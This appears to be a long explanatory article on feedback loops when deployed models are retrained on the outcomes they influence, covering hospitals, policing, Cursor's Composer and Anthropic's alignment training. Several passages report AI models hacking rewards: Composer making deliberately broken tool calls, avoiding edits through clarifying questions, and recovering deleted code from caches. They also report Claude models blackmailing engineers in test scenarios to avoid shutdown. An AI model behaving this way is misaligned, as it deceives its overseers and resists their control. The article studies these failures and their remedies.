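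Scores that settle can still lead to bad care. Suppose that, instead of using a cut-off, the doctors treat more intensively the higher the score, so that h(ρ) = 0.40 − 0.75ρ. Treatment at a score of 40 per cent still reduces the risk to 10 per cent. With repeated retraining, the score goes from 40 to 10, 32.5, 15.6 and 28.3 per cent, and eventually settles at about 22.9. The monitor then shows no error, because the predicted risk matches the share of patients who have the complication. But 229 patients a year now have it, compared with 100 if the original model had been kept.

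The hospital spends less on treatment at 22.9 per cent, so the comparison depends on its budget. Liley and colleagues define the goal as the fewest bad outcomes for a limited cost of intervention. They show by counterexample that repeated updating can fail to reach this goal even when the scores settle. They also show that measured performance can worsen even as the fitting method improves, which might lead managers to reject a better model.

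Despite their result, retraining on recent outcomes is fine if nobody acts on the score, for example when surgeons use a heart-surgery risk calculator only to tell patients their prospects.

### Evidence from intensive care

In October 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues published a simulation that estimates the size of the effect. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, they used 130,000 critical care admissions from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. The researchers simulated three ways in which a hospital might use such models:

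| What the simulated hospital did | Loss |
|---|---|
| Used a mortality model, then retrained it once | 9 to 39% of specificity |
| Used a kidney-injury model, then built a new mortality model | 8 to 15% of specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | 1 to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

Specificity is the share of survivors whom the mortality model correctly leaves unflagged. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that the retraining comparison held sensitivity, the share of deaths the model catches, at 90 per cent. So the retrained model caught as many deaths as before but raised more false alarms. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* describes the drop in specificity as a share of its original value. On that reading, a model's specificity would fall from 80 to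 49 per cent in the worst case, and false alarms would rise from 200 to about 510 per 1,000 survivors.

The second scenario shows that the damage can spread between models. A hospital that prevents kidney injuries also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so the early signs look less dangerous in its records than they are. A team building its first mortality model could train on these records without knowing that another model had influenced them. Vaid describes this as a "model-eat-model world".

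The simulation's results depend on assumptions about how often doctors act on predictions and how well the treatments work. Vaid and colleagues therefore recommend that developers simulate their updating strategy separately for each hospital. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on testing whether predictions change outcomes, cites other work with a similar result, in which heavy reliance on a model raised its false positive rate when the model later trained on data it had influenced.

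Nobody seems to have measured this damage directly in a live hospital. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) come closest in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, with data from two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For the model that predicted readmissions, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions may have begun to fall in the last year of a four-year period. Davis and colleagues point out that such a fall could mean either better care or a less accurate model.

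The other model predicted suicidal behaviour. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the median rose to 136, after the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group it was still 22. Neither case shows what retraining would have done. Davis and colleagues warn that when a successful tool has improved outcomes, retraining on those outcomes may end up "updating away useful signals".

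### Predictions that make themselves come true

A harmful prediction can look right because it brings about its own outcome, unlike the good prediction in the hospital example, which looked wrong because it prevented the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The centre keeps the treatment for the patients a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

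Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the centre has 100 patients of each type and used to treat them all. Six-month survival was 60 per cent among patients with slow tumours and 40 per cent among those with fast ones. Without treatment, survival in the fast group drops to 20 per cent, so 20 more patients die. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients is the AUC, here the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died. Guessing scores 0.5. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

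The AUC can also fall because a model is helping patients. If the first hospital also has 1,000 patients with a 10 per cent risk, its model starts with an AUC of 0.70. Treatment then lowers the high-risk group's risk to 10 per cent as well, and the AUC drops to 0.50. An operator who withdrew models when their AUC fell would withdraw this one and keep the one that was causing deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC means harm. It depends on whom the hospital treats under the model and whom it treated before:

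| Treated under the model | Treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

These rules apply to a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, the mix of patients stays the same, and the old policy treated everyone alike. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking a past deployment, not for approving a new model.

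Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks. In the same setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect on outcomes. A monitor set to detect changes in calibration will therefore raise an alarm about any model that affects outcomes, for better or worse. The researchers find that regulators' plans for monitoring medical software also focus on predictive performance.

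Retraining can strengthen a self-fulfilling prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance of survival, and the hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10 per cent. These patients then die without it, and the recalibrated model puts their chance at zero. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital's data wouldn't show the improvement.

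### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictions can also distort data without changing any outcomes, if they determine where people look. Predictive policing software sends patrols to areas where it predicts crime, then trains on the crimes those patrols record. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the software draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

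Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first three recorded crimes all happen to be in A, the urn changes like this:

| Recorded crimes | Red balls | Black balls | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The probability of this run is ½ × ⅔ × ¾, or one in four, and the same run in B is equally likely. So half the time, one of two identical areas gets 80 per cent of the patrols after only three recorded crimes. More data don't correct the imbalance. From the original starting point, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

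In the urn model, a small difference in crime between two areas leads to a large difference in policing. If the crime rate is 10 per cent in area A and 11 per cent in area B, nearly all patrols eventually go to B. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in two parts of Oakland. The busier area should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but in the simulation it eventually received all of them.

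Including crimes that residents report helps, because the reports don't depend on where the patrols go. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60 per cent. This is much closer but still too high, even though the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate.

The correction is to discard a larger share of the records from the places patrols visit most. Suppose areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10 per cent, and over 1,000 days an officer goes to A on 900 and to B on 100. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software then drops 90 per cent of the records from A and 10 per cent of those from B, which leaves about nine from each. In a simulation, Ensign and colleagues applied this filter to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial program. Its predictions then fluctuated widely around the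 correct shares.

The filter removes only the bias that comes from the patrols. If police record some kinds of crime more readily than others, or residents of one area are less willing to call them, the remaining records are still skewed. An American Mathematical Society column argues that no reweighting can fix this reliance on crime reports. It quotes Kristian Lum and William Isaac as saying that predictive policing "is predicting future policing, not future crime." Ensign and colleagues built on an earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac.

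### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general condition for retraining to settle. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. Each retraining fits the model to the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

The parameters converge to a single stable point if

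ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, so a larger γ means the loss rises faster as the parameters move away from their best values. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

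When this condition doesn't hold, retraining can fail to settle on a stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, any prediction of ½ or more makes the outcome 0, and any lower prediction makes it 1. The retrained model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, much as in the hospital example with the cut-off.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition for cases where only part of the data responds to the model. It replaces ε with (1 − α)ε, where α is the smallest share of unaffected data in any round. If at least half the data are always unaffected, the loop can tolerate twice as much feedback. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) showed that retraining converges in more cases when it also uses data from earlier rounds. This would help the hospital with the cut-off only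 a little, because no score is stable under its treatment rule. If it trained on the past two years instead of one, it would leave patients untreated every third year instead of every second.

A stable model need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In one of two equally common situations, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ, and the true probability is ½ + μ + εθ. In the other, the model predicts ½ − θ, and the true probability is ½ − μ − εθ. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but expected loss is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads in the first situation, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 83 per cent, although the true probability is then 77 per cent. Its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because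 its stronger predictions make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

This "optimum" is best only for prediction. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. If the coin stood for default, the optimal model would cause more of the high-risk borrowers to default. The stable point and the optimum are close together when ε is small, but both are defined without regard to the borrowers' welfare.

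### Ways to break the loop

An inexpensive first step is to record what people did with each prediction. Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients the predictions affected. Balcarcel and colleagues would also measure how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because when clinicians follow them closely, a fall in accuracy may be a sign of success. In the opening example, the log would show that doctors had treated all 1,000 patients, so nobody should mistake 10 per cent for the risk without treatment.

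However, a log can't show what would have happened without treatment. The policing correction works because each area has some chance of a patrol. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that reweighting hospital data also requires some randomness in who gets the intervention, but that hospitals often treat everyone whose score is above a fixed threshold. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a more general trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

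Liley and colleagues suggest a hold-out set, a random group of patients whom the hospital doesn't score, so that the score can't affect their care. If the hospital held out 100 of its 1,000 high-risk patients, it could estimate their untreated risk to within about 10 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to tell 40 per cent from 10. This would lead to about 30 extra complications a year, far fewer than the loop causes, but they would happen to patients from whom the hospital had withheld a treatment that works. A hold-out is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the treatment works, or when there isn't enough of it for everyone.

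Pausing the treatment for everyone would also give unbiased data, but Chen, Sjoding and Wiens note that the hospital would then have to furlough or reassign the staff who deliver it. They prefer a randomised trial where one is feasible. They developed a way to use the treated patients' data when estimating how well a model predicts untreated risk. In their experiments, this method selected the better model more reliably than using only the untreated patients' data, so it could get more information from a small comparison group.

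In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers avoid singling out individual patients by giving the model to some randomly chosen wards or hospitals and comparing their patients' outcomes with those elsewhere. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of such models, cites preliminary results from a trial of CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' records, in which deaths fell by 35.6 per cent. Such a trial directly measures whether the model helps patients, but it can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model may be out of date by the end.

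*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (2025) proposes studying a model that changes often by comparing patients just above and just below the treatment cut-off. Patients scoring 19 and 21 per cent are nearly alike, but only those at 21 per cent get treatment, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the treatment's effect. The method doesn't withhold treatment from anyone who would otherwise get it, but it provides little information about patients far from the cut-off, such as those at 40 per cent.

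Another option is to model the treatment explicitly. A causal model estimates the risk under each possible treatment, so the hospital's model would give one estimate of 40 per cent without treatment and another of 10 per cent with it. Retraining need not then merge the two numbers. This works best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, it requires assuming that the data include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

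Causal models can also predict less accurately than ordinary ones. In ordinary risk models, blood-pressure drugs often appear to raise a patient's risk, presumably because people who take them are usually less healthy. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) explains that fixing the drug's effect at its true causal value worsens the model's fit to the data. It proposes using an ordinary model for the first prediction and a causal one for any later change in treatment. A gate that compared only predictive accuracy could reject the causal model in favour of one that gets the drug's effect backwards.

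## What happens when training pursues the monitor's score?

Training on a monitor's score raises the score, but past some point it can worsen the performance the score is meant to measure. A training algorithm tries many small changes in behaviour and keeps whatever raises the score, so it tends to find any way to score well without performing well. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

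### When the signal and the target part

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, mention coding models that split code into artificially small functions to do well on a complexity metric. Suppose, to use made-up formulas, that a program split into n functions has a true readability of 10n − n², and that the metric adds 4n because it favours short functions:

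| Functions | Readability (target) | Metric (signal) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 21 | 33 |
| 5 | 25 | 45 |
| 7 | 21 | 49 |
| 9 | 9 | 45 |

An engineer who checked the metric on ordinary programs with one to five functions would find it ranked them perfectly. But a model trained on the metric would learn to write programs with seven functions, where the metric peaks, and these would be no more readable than programs with three. The check would miss this because it covered only programs that nobody had optimised for the metric.

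In general, write the signal as S = T + G, where T is the target, G is the gap between them, and higher is better. A small training step of size η moves the parameters up the slope of S, which changes the target by about

ΔT ≈ η ∇T·∇S = η (‖∇T‖² + ∇T·∇G)

The target T falls when ∇T·∇G < −‖∇T‖², that is, when the gap G falls faster than T rises along T's steepest upward direction. Early in training, T's slope is usually steep, and both T and the score S rise. Near T's peak its slope is almost zero, so even a small opposing slope in G is enough to make T fall. Where S peaks, ∇T = −∇G, so training that runs to the end goes past T's peak unless G is flat there.

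### A coding model retrained on its users

Composer is the coding model in Cursor, an editor for programmers. (Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November.) In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues, who worked on the model, described a loop that retrained Composer on its users' reactions and could release a new version as often as every five hours. It has five stages:

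1. Cursor puts the current version into service, and software in the editor records how users respond.
2. A data pipeline turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions into rewards.
3. The training software adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, which serve as the gate, to check for significant regressions.
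5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it.

No drift alarm starts this loop, because it runs continuously. Jackson and colleagues do not mention a person approving each version.

The speed has a technical purpose. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method for an earlier Cursor model, which suggests a programmer's next edit. If π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward, the slope of the average reward is

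∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

This holds only if the actions came from the model that is being updated. After each update, the old data no longer exactly match the model, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor trains on live users because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. But live training can only refine a model that already works. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that nobody would use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Simulated training also allows many attempts at the same task, whereas a live user provides only one.

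Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. After live training, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, although Cursor probably has enough traffic to measure such small differences.

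These gains are modest for a live product, and probably real. It's less clear that they all measure the target, because kept edits and dissatisfied messages are close to the reactions that the training rewards. Suppose Composer makes 100 edits, 80 easy and 20 risky, and users keep 95 per cent of the easy ones and half of the risky ones, or 86 in total. If Composer stopped attempting the risky edits, users would keep 76 out of 80. The share of edits kept would rise from 86 to 95 per cent, even though users got ten fewer useful edits. Composer at one point learned to avoid risky edits, though Jackson and colleagues do not say whether this affected the A/B test.

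### The broken tool calls

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor's training software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1, and the model has a probability p of succeeding. The expected reward for trying is

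p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A discarded example adds nothing, so a broken call pays whenever 2p − 1 is negative, which means whenever p is below one half. Take 100 tasks, of which 60 are easy (an 80 per cent chance of success) and 40 hard (30 per cent):

| | Tries every task | Breaks the call on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from easy tasks | 48 − 12 = 36 | 36 |
| Reward from hard tasks | 12 − 28 = −16 | 0 |
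| Total reward | 20 | 36 |
| Tasks completed | 60 | 48 |

The reward rises by 80 per cent while the number of completed tasks falls by a fifth.

Jackson and colleagues describe the malformed calls as deliberate, but a model can produce them without a plan. Each failed attempt at a hard task makes the model slightly less likely to try and slightly more likely to do anything else, including make a malformed call. The training software discards malformed calls, so training never makes them less likely again.

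Cursor's team fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores c, it has a higher expected score than trying the task when the chance of success, p, is below (1 + c)/2. At c = −1 that limit is zero, so trying is always at least as good. A milder penalty such as c = −0.5 would still favour broken calls on tasks with less than a 25 per cent chance of success. Jackson and colleagues do not say who noticed the broken calls, or how.

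Giving a score of zero for doing nothing can also be sensible. In Jain's simplified version of the reward for edit suggestions, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the model should make no suggestion when p is below 25 per cent, which is what Cursor wanted. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

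### The clarifying questions

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in the reward, this incentive never reversed, no matter how rarely the model edited, and that the editing rate drops precipitously without intervention. The team caught this through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the rate stabilised.

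This was harder to fix than the broken tool calls, which are never useful and can all count as failures. A question is the right response to an ambiguous request, and if every question scored −1, Composer would presumably stop asking and guess instead. Someone had to decide how much asking was reasonable and find a reward that produced it. Jackson and colleagues do not publish the new formula.

Repairs of this kind seem to be routine. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that staff watch the model for unexpected behaviour during its simulated training and occasionally add rewards to correct it. At one stage the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another the only tool it used was the terminal. So a program carries out the retraining, but people still adjust the rewards.

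### Are live users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, since every step between the user's reaction and the reward may contain a loophole. But they argue that live training also makes hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack in effect produces a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

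Neither hack depended on fooling a user. A broken tool call presumably annoyed the person whose task it ended, but the training software had already discarded the example. When the model asked clarifying questions, the reward did not account for the work left undone. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching the questions and do not mention user complaints. Their account supports the narrower claim that live use produces evidence of cheating, which staff can find if they look.

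The claim that simulations invite their own kinds of cheating has better support. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which an AI agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it, with the program's tests as the reward. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside programming interface. Live training avoids this loophole because a real user who wants a new feature has no deleted copy of it. Cassano also reports that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks there. But Cursor caught both shortcuts by using AI agents as monitors, so cheating in a simulation can be detected.

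Users are also poor judges of some kinds of quality. Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security hole that nobody finds for six months still counts as one the user kept. People may reward what they like over what is good for them, as with the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. That should help with quality, but it lengthens the delay in the loop.

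Cursor's gate is a check that doesn't rely on users' reactions. One of its tests, CursorBench, uses tasks from the company's own engineering sessions, because Cursor found that public benchmarks match real usefulness only loosely. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. Such a test can catch a hack learned from live users only if the behaviour also appears in the test. Nobody outside Cursor seems to have compared how often hacks survive in live and simulated training. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the infrastructure, points out in the podcast that a bad attempt in live training spoils somebody's work, whereas in simulation it only wastes computing time.

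### Models that train on their own confidence

Composer's loop at least has people's reactions to learn from. In test-time adaptation, a model updates itself on the data it meets in service without any outcomes at all. For example, an image classifier trained on clear photographs might adapt in this way when fog comes in. An influential method called Tent adjusts the model after each batch of images to reduce the entropy of its predictions:

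H(y) = −Σ y_c ln y_c

Here y_c is the probability that the model gives to category c. If it gives an image a 70 per cent chance of showing a car and a 30 per cent chance of showing a truck, the entropy is 0.61. At 95 and 5 per cent, the entropy is 0.20. The update makes the model more confident that the image shows a car, whether or not it does.

Minimising entropy can work well for a while, presumably because a decent model's most likely answer is often right. On a standard test with about 750,000 corrupted photographs, a refined version called ETA was 43.8 per cent accurate, compared with 18.0 per cent for the same model without adaptation. But a model can also minimise entropy by giving the same answer to every image, as *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) explains, and this is much easier. A classifier that always answers "car" with complete certainty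 has an entropy of zero, the best possible score, but with 1,000 equally common categories it would be right only 0.1 per cent of the time.

When a model trains on its own answers, each wrong answer makes the next ones less reliable. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, names this error accumulation as one of two main problems. The other is that the model forgets what it learned in its original training. The survey covers only data drift. Greater confidence wouldn't help with concept drift, because the model still wouldn't learn that the right answer has changed.

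Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, showed that earlier tests had been too short to reveal the damage. They built a test with 7.5 million images per run, ten times longer than before, in which one kind of corruption gradually fades into another. They define collapse as accuracy below that of the same model without adaptation. All but one of the leading methods they tested eventually collapsed, including some with built-in protection against it. They then tried the simplest remedy they could think of, which was to return the model to its original weights every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. Some of their results, in per cent accuracy:

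| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA with regular resets) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

RDumb uses essentially the same training score as ETA, so comparing the two gives a fairly direct measure of what resets contribute. At medium difficulty, accuracy was 1.1 per cent with ETA and 38.9 per cent with RDumb. EATA's penalty, a form of leakage, also worked in these tests, but with a different type of network EATA was 38.5 per cent accurate at medium difficulty, compared with 42.0 per cent without adaptation.

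A simpler correction never collapsed. It recalculates the average and spread of the network's internal signals for each batch and trains nothing. Errors cannot build up because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next. Its accuracy was 42.6, 27.9 and 6.8 per cent, worse than RDumb's but much better than with no adaptation.

A scheduled reset rolls the model back at set times, without waiting for an alarm. It doesn't fix the faulty score, but it limits how long the model is trained to improve it. Maharana and colleagues call the original model a "stability anchor", though it differs from the weather balloons that anchor satellite corrections. The balloons measure the real atmosphere, whereas the original model may be badly wrong about the new images and is useful only because its errors don't grow.

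### Test-time adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods do better, but collapse remains common on the hardest long test. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran ten published methods with the same type of network, and six did worse on the hard version than no adaptation. The method from *Ranked Entropy Minimization*, which was designed to prevent collapse, did very well on the easy and medium versions with another network. On the hard version it averaged 11.0 per cent, compared with 14.8 without adaptation, and its results varied widely between runs. EATA scored 0.8 on the hard version in these reruns, compared with 8.7 in 2023, so a method's success also seems to depend on details of how researchers run it.

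Fixed resets are no longer the best remedy. After each one, the model has to relearn what it had adapted to, and *RDumb++* (2026) points out that a reset on a fixed schedule can come too early, discarding useful learning, or too late, after the collapse. Lim and colleagues trigger a reset with a different signal from the one they train on:

Cₜ = Σ p̂_c ln p̂_c

p̂ summarises the model's predictions over a whole batch. If the model confidently labels one image "car" and another "truck", each prediction has an entropy of about zero, but together they give an even split and a low C. If it confidently labels both "car", C is high. The training score is equally good in both cases, so only C distinguishes a confident model from a collapsed one. When C exceeds its running average, the software resets the layers nearest the output, and the larger the excess, the more layers it resets.

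On the hard version, accuracy with ROID, a strong recent method, was 12.5 per cent without resets, 15.4 per cent with fixed resets and 22.2 per cent with the adaptive resets. Even the best of these results means the model is wrong almost four times in five. On the easier versions, fixed resets made ROID slightly worse and adaptive resets improved it by about two percentage points.

C can also raise false alarms, since a camera on a motorway really does see mostly cars. The running average helps, because a stream that is always lopsided raises the threshold too. Lim and colleagues also found that false alarms do little harm. In one test, lowering the threshold caused more unnecessary resets but still improved accuracy. A false alarm here discards only some recent learning, whereas in the courier company's loop it would mean training on bad data.

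### Language models that mark their own answers

Similar problems occur when language models train without an answer key. In one common approach, the model answers a maths problem many times, and the most frequent answer earns the reward. Suppose the model gives the right answer 45 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 55 per cent of the time. The wrong answer usually wins the vote, so training makes it more common. Agreement rises towards 100 per cent while accuracy falls towards zero. If the percentages were reversed, the same training would push accuracy towards 100 per cent. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how right answers disappear during this training and criticises earlier remedies for treating bad votes as a fixed property of the data.

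According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), self-rewarding methods often help early on and then collapse with prolonged training. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently produced reward hacking on 512 or more. The paper traces this to a shared direction in the updates, through which reinforcing an answer to one problem changes the answers to others. Removing that shared part prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. Models that were confident at the start never collapsed, even in much longer runs. However, the theory's predictions of collapse were right no more often than a rule that always predicted it.

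*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that majority votes can sometimes replace checked answers. If the errors across a batch of votes have no common component, they should largely cancel out, and the update will resemble one based on correct answers. In the notation above, G then has almost no slope, even though many individual rewards are wrong. The paper describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

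### Training on cases like the test

The natural fix for a failed test is to train the model on more cases like the ones it failed, and an automatic loop that retrains on flagged failures does the same. Researchers at Anthropic tried this on a failure in which some AI models, in fictional test scenarios, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. The longer account of the work, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), compares several kinds of training, mostly on a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, and Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them.

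The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well. That reduced misbehaviour on this test only to 15 per cent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on scenarios of this kind. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training cases. Training a model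 against a monitor that reads its reasoning is similarly risky because the reasoning may come to look harmless while the behaviour stays the same.

Some training that looked much less like the test improved behaviour more broadly. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model has nothing to gain by misbehaving. With about 3 million tokens of this data, Sonnet 4 did as well on the original test as with 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit. In another experiment, training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution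 documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on data unlike the test was not enough by itself to reduce misbehaviour much. Claude rewrote each draft answer in the advice data to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out that step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time, hardly less than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues think the best data work because the model learns reasons as well as actions from them, but they do not claim to understand the effect fully.

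The audits also cover a finite set of situations, and the experiments used mainly small and medium-sized models. The researchers compared many datasets by their scores on the blackmail and sabotage tests, which tunes the method to those tests to some degree, even when the training data look nothing like them. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it. They write that developers would have to prevent this by making the rewards themselves consistent with the constitution.

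## Can AI agents run the whole repair?

AI agents can run most of a repair when a good test for the fault already exists, but people still choose the tests and define the behaviour they want. Kutasov and colleagues designed datasets themselves to stop models from blackmailing people. In other Anthropic studies from 2026, language-model agents did this work instead. They investigated a fault in another model, wrote training data or whole training methods, retrained the model and measured the result.

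### From one bad answer to a retrained model

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that needs only one example of bad behaviour to start. Suppose an automated audit catches a model abandoning a correct answer because the user disagreed, a fault known as sycophancy. The agent receives that exchange, and a language model describes what seems to have gone wrong. This description becomes the first hypothesis about which category of requests is likely to trigger the same fault.

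A3 then makes new hypotheses by changing at most two things about an old one, such as the topic or the structure of the conversation. For each hypothesis, it writes 20 requests that should trigger the fault and 20 harmless counterparts. Before proposing more, A3 checks how often the model failed on earlier hypotheses and how often it was too defensive on the harmless requests. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses produce 2,000 to 2,400 requests.

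Without the harmless requests, A3 could fix sycophancy by training a model never to change its answer when a user disagrees. In the harmless version of the example, the model's first answer was wrong and the user's correction was right, so the model should accept the correction.

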